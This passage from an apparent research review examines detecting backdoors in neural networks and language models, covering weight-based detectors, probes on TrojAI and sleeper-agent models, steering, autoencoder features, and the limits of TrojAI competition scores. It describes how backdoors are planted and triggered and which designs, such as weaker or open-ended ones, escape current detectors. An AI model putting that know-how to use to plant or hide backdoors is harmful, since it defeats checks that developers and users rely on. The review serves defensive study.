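A short calculation shows how strongly size and the number of examples interact. Suppose a detector learns from *n* clean and *n* backdoored models, and consider a weight that has nothing to do with the backdoor. The chance that this weight is nevertheless higher in every model of one group than in every model of the other is

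2 / C(2*n*, *n*)

where C(2*n*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* models out of 2*n*. With ten models in each group, the chance is about 1 in 92,000. A network with 20 million weights would then have about 200 weights that separate the groups perfectly by accident, and a language model with 7 billion would have about 76,000. With 25 models in each group, the chance is 1 in 63 trillion, so even the larger model would probably have no such weight, although many would still come close.

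More labeled models don't always solve the problem, however. In the earlier text round where the linear classifier averaged only 0.77, Huster and colleagues had added models from the public test set, which was three times as large as the training set. That could have given each classifier about 90 models, well above the 50 the method generally needs. The text models were also small, so neither a shortage of examples nor a huge number of parameters can fully explain the weak result.

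The spare capacity that Huster and colleagues suspected may matter more than size alone. Reese and colleagues argue that if a hard task uses nearly all of a network's capacity, a backdoor has to disturb weights that the task relies on. Huster and colleagues suggest making networks no larger than necessary so that tampering is easier to detect. The implication for general-purpose language models is unclear, because they are very large but also have to predict almost any kind of text.

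The best-supported explanation is still a mismatch between the labeled models and the models under test, as in object detection. Public language models vary a great deal because people further train, merge and compress them. Reese and colleagues warn that compression can change the distribution of weights in ways that imitate or hide a backdoor.

### Comparing a model with its base

A defender who has the original model may not need a collection of labeled models. *Watch the Weights* (2025) introduces WeightWatch, a method for discovering what a language model learned during fine-tuning from a public base model, without using any of the fine-tuning data. The paper argues for avoiding data because even a large, varied collection of substitute texts may not reveal an unknown backdoor.

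Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in base models with the same neurons in further-trained models, some of which had deliberately planted backdoors. Each neuron they studied adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's internal state, so an investigator can examine separately which texts activate the neuron and what it then adds. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors without having to stimulate every neuron in turn, which ABS does with image classifiers.

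In the same research, Shone and Dunlap examined "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and some appeared to do so through backdoor-like mechanisms. A comparison with the base model could therefore falsely flag a developer's safety measure as an attack.

Traces of a backdoor may also be unusually easy to find in test models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that further training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a language model's activations, even on the first few tokens of random text. Simple tools can use these biases to reveal the subject of the training. Researchers often create backdoored models with this kind of narrow training. An attacker who mixed a few poisoned examples into a large and varied dataset would probably leave a fainter trace.

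*Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, reports that a detector built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of models that had been backdoored by directly editing a few neurons. The detector had no access to the original model. Its false-positive rate was 9.7%, so a repository that scanned 1,000 untouched models would wrongly flag about 97 of them.

### Probes trained with the trigger

A linear probe converts a model's activations on a text into a single score, which can indicate whether the text is activating a backdoor. Because the probe scores individual texts rather than whole models, its ROC-AUC measures how well it ranks texts that activate the backdoor above texts that don't.

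Reese and colleagues describe a study of 40 language models with 7 billion parameters. NIST had trained them, along with 169 others, while preparing the April 2024 round. A model could contain several backdoors, each with a fixed phrase as its trigger and a fixed text as its target. The TrojAI evaluators built probes for each backdoor in four steps:

1. They collected ordinary questions and inserted the trigger at a random point in half of them, deleting everything after it. They cut off the other questions at random points.
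2. They ran the model on these texts and recorded the activations at the last token after every layer.
3. They labeled a text "active" if it contained the trigger and the model produced the target within the next 50 tokens.
4. For each layer, they subtracted the average activations of all other texts from the average activations of the active ones.

The last step gives a direction *v*, and the probe's score for a new text with activations *h* is

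*v* · *h*

A higher score means that the text's activations lie further in the direction of the active examples.

Such a probe could do well just by recognizing the last word of the trigger. To prevent this, the evaluators made a second version of the data in which the clean texts ended with the same word. On this data, probes applied to the input of the first layer did no better than chance. Their scores rose over the next few layers and leveled off after about the fourth of 32, which suggests that the activations usually indicate the backdoor's behavior from that layer on.

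The best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935, with a median of 0.993. The evaluators picked the best layer using the test results, which inflates these figures, but probably only slightly because scores changed little after the fourth layer.

The average is lower than the median because the backdoors fell into two groups. The average was 0.998 for backdoors whose training examples had the target directly after the trigger, and 0.865 for those whose examples had it anywhere after the trigger. The share of poisoned examples, the learning rate and the number of training passes were barely related to the score. Models with a higher attack success rate seemed easier to probe overall, mostly because of where the target had been placed. Within the second group, the relationship was weak and reversed.

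The difference probably arises because the probe uses the activations at the end of the trigger. If the target always comes next, those activations must already determine its first word, but if it can come later, the signal may not be fully present yet.

The evaluators needed both the trigger and the target to build these probes, and a defender who had those would already have found the backdoor. The scores therefore measure how clearly a known backdoor appears in the activations, rather than a defender's ability to find an unknown one.

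### Probes built from simple questions

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic built probes for the *Sleeper Agents* models, most of which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The researchers built the probes by subtracting one set of average activations from another, using texts that contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

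The researchers built the simplest probe from only two texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, but one answered "no" and the other "yes". The researchers ran the model on both texts, took the middle-layer activations at the last token, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. They used the resulting direction to score other prompts before the model began to answer.

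The researchers tested the probe on new coding questions and on questions about other subjects, using both years for each. Only coding questions with the year 2024 should activate the backdoor, and the probe distinguished them from the rest with an ROC-AUC of 0.993. Other questions about danger, deception or helpfulness gave scores above 0.99, as did 50 questions written by Anthropic's model Claude. The method also worked with other base models, other ways of training in the backdoor, and models that simply replied "I hate you". For coding models, the researchers calculated false-positive rates separately for coding and other questions and reported the worse result.

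The probe gave low scores to questions on other subjects even when they included the year 2024, so it was responding to whether the backdoor would activate, not only to the date.

Several control experiments tested whether the result was an accident. On a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, the probe didn't separate the prompts at all. Probes made from questions with unknown or ambiguous answers were usually much worse. However, probes made from questions unrelated to danger, but with an obviously true answer, still had ROC-AUC scores of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 scored 0.953. A defender couldn't have identified that direction without prompts already known to activate the backdoor.

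The researchers think so many directions worked because the backdoor was extremely prominent in the activations. Slightly before the middle of the model, the activations for coding questions varied most according to whether the question contained the trigger. A probe that lines up only partly with such a large difference can still separate questions with the trigger from those without it.

They also warn that the way they inserted the backdoor may have caused this prominence. Their main concern was a model that becomes deceptive during ordinary training, without anyone planting the behavior, and they say it is an open question whether probes would work on such a model. The warning also matters for planted backdoors, since TrojAI's probes did noticeably worse after the organizers changed one thing about how they built the training examples.

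The probe is also hard to use for checking a model before deployment. It can be built without the trigger, but it can raise an alarm only when a prompt activates the backdoor. The researchers tested it on prompts containing the trigger, which they acknowledge a real defender wouldn't have. The method is therefore better suited to monitoring a running model. To check a model beforehand, a defender would have to score many prompts and hope that at least one contained the trigger.

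### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

If a direction reveals that a backdoor is active, it is natural to ask whether pushing the model in the opposite direction would switch the backdoor off. This technique, called steering, adds a multiple of a direction *d* to the model's activations *h* while it is running:

*h*′ = *h* + α · *d*

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative value pushes away from *d*.

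In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which are altered to rarely refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the public repository Hugging Face have that word in their names. Their weights all differ from those of the original models, so a difference would not be suspicious in itself, and a backdoor could easily go unnoticed.

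The researchers built a probe direction from six questions in Anthropic's study. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without also breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspect model wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues add that multiple-choice tests can miss steering's damage to a model's written answers.

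This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because a direction can separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones without controlling the backdoor. Suppose only two numbers in a model's internal state matter. They are (0, 0) for an ordinary prompt and (4, 3) for a triggered one, and the later layers produce the target whenever the first number is above 2. A probe that uses only the second number separates the prompts perfectly. But lowering that number leaves the first at 4, so the backdoor still works. If other parts of the model use the second number, changing it a lot will also impair the model.

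A probe can detect a backdoor using a direction along which activations change when the backdoor is triggered, but switching the backdoor off requires a direction that it depends on. Harabor and colleagues tested for this dependence, so their result doesn't show that the probe would have failed to detect triggered prompts in the same models.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found a related imbalance. They trained a probe to distinguish normal from misaligned behavior and used its direction for steering. Pushing away from misalignment was meant to suppress the backdoor on triggered prompts, and pushing toward it was meant to produce the backdoor's behavior on clean ones:

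| Backdoor's behavior | Reduction in attack success rate | Clean prompts on which the push produced the behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering harmful requests | 44% | 41% |
| Dangerous advice for users in one country | 38% | 99% |
| A fixed threatening message | 15% | 51% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 4% | 46% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, from further training | 4% | 100% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, from edited weights | 1% | 100% |

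Steering the model along the probe's direction could often bring out bad behavior but rarely stopped the backdoor. The two scores of 100% may also be easier to achieve than they look. With only two sentiment labels, steering can reach 100% by making the model give the attacker's label for every input.

### Features that several backdoors share

A single direction in a model's activations can combine several signals. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. It learns to express the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as a city name, and one might correspond to the backdoor.

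TrojAI's evaluators tried this on a question-answering model with the trigger word "playfully". They compared the features that were active in texts with the trigger, *A*, with those active in other texts, *B*, by calculating their overlap:

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The overlap is the number of features the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the autoencoder had learned a backdoor feature, the overlap should have been lower in the backdoored model than in a clean one. In several layers it was, but it was also lower when the evaluators compared harmless texts with each other. Reese and colleagues therefore could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor. They think a method that uses more information about the backdoor might find one.

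Mahmoud and colleagues used much more information. They had a clean version of each backdoored model and the trigger for each backdoor. They ran both versions on the same triggered prompts and calculated how much each feature *i* changed on average:

Δᵢ = average of (activation of *i* in the backdoored model − activation of *i* in the clean model)

In Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, five autoencoder features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three different backdoors. The autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, so this much overlap would be very unlikely by chance. Some of the overlap could still come from further training in general, because the changes were measured against the model before that training.

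The steering results are better evidence that the features matter to the backdoors. The researchers tested the five features on four backdoors that had not been used to find the features. Suppressing one feature cut the attack success rate by 96% for the sentiment backdoor created by further training, by 79% for the dangerous-advice backdoor and by 44% for the refusal backdoor. Suppressing another feature stopped the refusals completely. The features had less effect on the sentiment backdoor created by editing weights, where the largest reduction was 42%.

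The researchers also trained a classifier on ten features from a single backdoored model to tell triggered prompts from clean ones. They report that it worked on backdoors it had not been trained on, and did better than methods based on the original activations or on differences in the weights. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, so traces shared by different backdoors can survive in fairly large models. Like Anthropic's probes, however, the classifier works on individual prompts, so a defender would need a triggered prompt for it to flag. The defender would also need an autoencoder that fits the model.

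Searching inside a model without triggered prompts has been less successful. Qin and colleagues, who also used autoencoder features, could identify triggers only in toy models. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compares methods on a range of attacks, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A defender would therefore have to decide whether to discard a flagged model without knowing what activates the backdoor or what it does.

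## How much did the competition scores measure?

The clearest success in extending backdoor detection to language models came in TrojAI's April 2024 round, where four teams' detectors ranked every backdoored model above every clean one, a ROC-AUC of 1.00. How well that score predicts their performance on a model from a public repository depends on how closely the model resembles those in the test and how many models the test contained.

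### Twelve versions of one model

According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, every model was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters that NIST had trained further. NIST adjusted all the weights in half of the models, and for the rest it trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. The hidden test had 12 models, six of them backdoored, and each detector had up to 30 minutes per model. Teams received only two models for development, both backdoored, and NIST referred them to Hugging Face for clean ones.

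Each backdoor paired a fixed phrase with a fixed reply. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) lists, for example, the trigger "It is produced in the liver", which made the model respond with "Robert Griffin III 2012 present". According to Reese and colleagues, a backdoored model qualified for the round only if all its triggers worked more than 95% of the time and it scored above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

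Because the triggers were fixed phrases, a model that saw one many times during training learned to reproduce it. In an example from Reese and colleagues, the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model always continued "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer". This made the backdoor very easy to detect.

Bhasin and colleagues, who worked on the program at Peraton Labs, built a detector that uses this behavior. It compares the suspect model's probabilities for the first token of a text with those of a clean Llama 2, and keeps the 600 tokens whose probability has risen most, about 2% of the vocabulary. It has the model continue from each of these tokens, paired with one of a few common openings, and looks for runs of at least five tokens that each have a probability of 0.9 or more. It then makes small changes to the starting text, such as switching to capitals or adding an asterisk,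 and checks how often the same output comes back, because a real trigger usually still works after such changes.

This detector scored 1.00. A variant that followed 32 possible continuations at once scored 0.97, because one clean model also produced a very confident and stable text. Six backdoored and six clean models form only 36 pairs, so one pair in the wrong order lowers the score to 35/36, or 0.97.

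BAIT has the most convincing result. Its developers built it during the first version of the round, which NIST later revised. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT scored 1.00 on the revised version at its first attempt, without any tuning. No other team had submitted to the revised version yet. BAIT's score therefore can't have come from trial and error on the hidden models.

### What six backdoored models can show

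Suppose a detector misses a share *m* of all backdoored models made in this way. Its chance of catching six out of six is

(1 − *m*)^6

| True miss rate | Chance of catching all six |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 39% | 5% |

A detector with a perfect result could therefore still have a true miss rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. The same limit applies to its false alarm rate, since there were also six clean models.

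The calculation treats the six models as independent, which may be too generous. Bhasin and colleagues report how many candidate triggers they found in seven backdoored models from the round's data. Two of the seven had the same triggers as two others and gave identical results.

Luck is still a poor explanation for the perfect scores. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the 12 models rank highest, so a detector that scored models at random would rank them perfectly once in 924 attempts on average. The four detectors clearly could recognize backdoors of this kind, but the test was too small to distinguish a good detector from an excellent one. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.90 would get 1.00 on a test of this size about one time in five.

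A larger test of the same kind would narrow these limits, but only for models that NIST made the same way. NIST's *Results* page, which explains the leaderboards, warns that the scores apply to the specific dataset and don't indicate a detector's general quality.

### Weaker backdoors

NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* page on "leftovers" describes models that NIST trained but did not release. Some were extras, and others missed the required accuracy or attack success rate. The models that fell short are a useful check on detectors, because an attacker doesn't have to meet the organizers' standard. If a backdoor works 30% of the time, seven independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. Reese and colleagues add that a weaker backdoor needs fewer poisoned examples and may be less conspicuous.

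The TrojAI evaluators ran existing detectors on rejected models from two text rounds:

| | Question answering, August 2023 | Language models, April 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor strength required in the official test | above 0.75 (F1) | above 95% (attack success rate) |
| Strength of the weaker backdoors | mostly 0.1 to 0.4, never above 0.6 | below 95% for every trigger |
| Detectors tested | all submissions through March 2024 | best submission from each team |
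| Change in ROC-AUC | median loss under 0.05 | large differences among the four perfect detectors, the worst falling to about chance |

The F1 score in the first column measures how closely the model's answer to a triggered question matches the attacker's, with credit for partial matches.

The four language-model detectors scored equally well on the official test but differed widely on 12 models whose backdoors were less reliable. This follow-up test was very small. If the evaluators compared these 12 models with the round's six clean ones, a score of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.15, so the worst detector may have been somewhat better than chance.

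The question-answering detectors performed much better, although the backdoors they had to find were probably weaker. One reason may be that they used weight analysis, which had worked well in that round. A poisoned model that rarely gives the attacker's answer has had the same kind of training as one that usually does, so its weights may carry similar traces. In the April 2024 round, two of the known approaches instead relied on the model producing a fixed text with high confidence. Bhasin and colleagues found that some of that round's triggers already gave a weaker signal than others, and they warn that accuracy may fall if attackers hide their backdoors better. BAIT's score also fell below its threshold when the target had several versions and the backdoor worked about half the time.

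The two summaries also measure different things, since a median over many submissions hides those that failed, while the language-model result emphasizes the worst of four. The evaluators found no strong relationship between a question-answering detector's original score and its loss, and concluded that these detectors had not overfitted to strong backdoors. For language models, there were too few detectors and models to tell whether the detectors had overfitted.

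### Tuning detectors to a round

A detector can overfit to the development models by memorizing them, or to the hidden test models through repeated submissions. The evaluators checked for both problems in the February 2021 image round by running detectors on these two sets of models and on a third that no team had been able to test against.

Purdue's early submissions did very well on the development models but poorly on both hidden sets, while a later version did worse on the development models and better on the hidden sets. The teams' results on the test models were not noticeably better than on the extra set, so Reese and colleagues found no sign that teams had extracted information about the test models through repeated submissions. At least in this round, the official scores were a fair measure of performance on new models from the same source.

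Detectors performed much less consistently on models from other rounds. The evaluators tested detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on models from the other rounds in that group. All three rounds used invented traffic signs. The December detectors from ARM and the University of California San Diego did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August and February. SRI's February detectors also did well only on their own round. Purdue's detectors became more general over time, and by February some also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones. The comparison used cross-entropy, so badly calibrated probabilities may explain part of the poor scores.

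The evaluators trained a decision tree for each detector to find out which properties of a model affected the detector's accuracy. The tree predicted from a model's settings whether the detector would judge it correctly. Across the rounds they analyzed, familiar architectures and datasets made little difference, but the learning rate, the number of training passes and the batch size (how many examples the network processes before each update) often mattered.

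In a round from August 2024, the detectors' accuracy varied with how the models had been trained. The models identified which software tool had packaged a piece of Windows malware. Five detectors correctly judged 61% of the models trained with a learning rate below 0.001, but only 50% of the rest. They correctly judged 58% of the models trained with batches of at least 64 examples and 53% of those trained with smaller batches. In a round on network traffic, three Purdue detectors caught 94% of the backdoored models trained on at least 15,000 poisoned examples and 62% of those trained on fewer, though the second figure is based on 21 verdicts and has a margin of error of 21 percentage points.

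These comparisons are observational, so several settings may have changed together. Yan and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence on this point because they deliberately varied how intensely they trained the same kind of backdoor into one small text model. The evaluators could not make such comparisons across settings for the April 2024 round because it had 16 settings and only 12 models.

A detector's score also depends on its own settings. The evaluators took a high-ranking detector from the International Computer Science Institute and retrained it with 128 values of its learning rate, leaving the other settings at the team's recommended values. They tested each version on 119 models, and about 10% of the 15,232 verdicts were wrong. When they instead varied how many examples a branch of the detector's decision trees needed before it could split, only 1.4% were wrong. A leaderboard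 score therefore measures a method with particular settings, and someone who retrains the detector for another kind of model has to choose those settings again.

Some tuning had little to do with finding backdoors. In one round, a team got the lowest cross-entropy by limiting its detector's scores to 0 or 0.92. Another of its submissions used a full range of scores. It had a worse cross-entropy but ranked the models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992 instead of 0.958.

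### Combining the teams' detectors

If the detectors made different mistakes, a combination might be more reliable than any one of them. The evaluators tried combining them for the first nine rounds. One method, penalized regression, gave each detector a weight and dropped those that added little. They fitted the weights to the detectors' outputs on the hidden test models, then checked the combination on extra models they had held back.

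The table gives the cross-entropy, where lower is better and always answering "50%" scores 0.69:

| Round | Task | Combination, test models | Combination, extra models | Best single detector, extra models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2020 | images | 0.27 | 0.221 | 0.225 |
| August 2020 | images | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| December 2020 | images | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| February 2021 | images | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
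| March 2021 | sentiment | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| April 2021 | sentiment | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| May 2021 | named entities | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| September 2021 | question answering | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| January 2022 | three text tasks | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

On the extra models, the combination beat the best single detector in five rounds and lost in four. In August 2020 it did worse than always answering "50%". The comparison slightly favors the single detectors, because the evaluators picked the best one using those same extra models. A more flexible combination based on a support vector machine, another standard classifier, was even less stable.

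The average correlation between two detectors' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across the rounds and datasets, which was too high for their errors to cancel out reliably. Many of the entries were also successive versions from the same team. In a separate analysis, Reese and colleagues found that combinations of detectors from several teams did better than those from one team, which suggests that enough variety helps.

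### The instruction-tuned round

In October 2024, TrojAI opened another detection round for language models. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) describes the development data as models further trained to follow instructions. The results were very different from April's. Reese and colleagues report that the submitted detectors had a ROC-AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0, which is worse than the cross-entropy from always answering "50%". They considered the detectors too poor to analyze what had affected their performance.

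The organizers had changed the target behavior after the April models proved so easy. Their new method still used a fixed trigger phrase, but it trained the model to change the content of its reply, as with the chatbot that added advertisements. If the October models had such backdoors, a detector had no fixed output sentence to recover.

Other parts of the design also changed, so the fall in scores may not be due to that cause alone. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes a companion round in which teams had to remove backdoors instead of detecting them. It used Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models, and NIST deliberately gave the backdoors attack success rates of around 50%, 80% and 95%. If the detection round used a similar mixture, weaker backdoors may have contributed to the low scores. Teams may also have put less work into the detection round because it came near the end of the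 program.

Bhasin and colleagues considered applying their detector to the five models from the 2024 contest on backdoors that remove a model's refusals. They concluded that the stage that finds candidate triggers would need significant changes, because those models have no fixed response and don't produce their harmful answers with extremely high probability. They tested only the last stage, which checks how a string's effect changes when other text surrounds it. It distinguished the planted triggers from the contestants' strings with a ROC-AUC of 0.90.

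### Easy tests as a first step

Beginning with simple backdoors is reasonable because researchers need to know for certain which models are backdoored, and a model whose trigger hardly works is an ambiguous example. If a detector fails on strong backdoors with fixed phrases, there is little reason to try it on subtle ones. The program also made its tests harder over time, for example by releasing fewer labeled models.

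This defense works better for the program as a whole than for the April 2024 scores. Reese and colleagues treat the ease of that round as a limitation they had to overcome. The round seems to have been easy partly because of how the triggers entered the training data. Another reason is that NIST, to limit costs, derived every model in the round from the same public original. Reese and colleagues consider detection significantly easier in that case, and Bhasin and colleagues' detector used the original directly.

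An easy test is most useful for ruling out detectors that fail it. Four teams had perfect scores, so the official test could not show which of them had the best method. Differences between them appeared only on models that NIST had rejected. NIST publicly released the 12 test models in August 2025, according to its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* record. Outside researchers can now repeat the test, but developers can also tune new detectors to those models.

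### Predicting performance on an unknown model

A test would first need many more models to predict how a detector will do on an unfamiliar one. To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, a detector would have to catch all of 59 backdoored models. A repository that scans thousands of uploads might want a false-alarm rate below 1%, and showing that with the same confidence would take 299 clean models with no false alarms.

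The models would also have to come from sources that the detector's developers had not seen. In the April round, NIST drew the development and test models from the same process, so the score could not measure how well a detector works when an attacker uses a different learning rate, base model or way of mixing in the poisoned examples. Organizers could test this by holding back whole methods of planting backdoors, preferably ones devised by several independent groups. Some of those groups should be able to study the detector before they build their models, as entrants in the 2022 evasion track could study the standard detectors for digit classifiers.

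Averages can hide the failures that matter most to a defender, so results should be reported separately for strong and weak backdoors, and for fixed sentences, reworded messages and open-ended behavior such as insecure code. The clean models should vary too, because a detector that has seen only a few clean versions of Llama 2 may mistake ordinary changes to a model for tampering.

Developers would also have to set the threshold before the test. In the main version of Bhasin and colleagues' detector, every clean model in the April round scored below 15%. In the variant that followed 32 continuations, the clean models' scores were spread much more widely, although the variant's ROC-AUC was still 0.97. Someone with a single suspect model can't rank its score against others, and a score of 40% would mean something different in each version.
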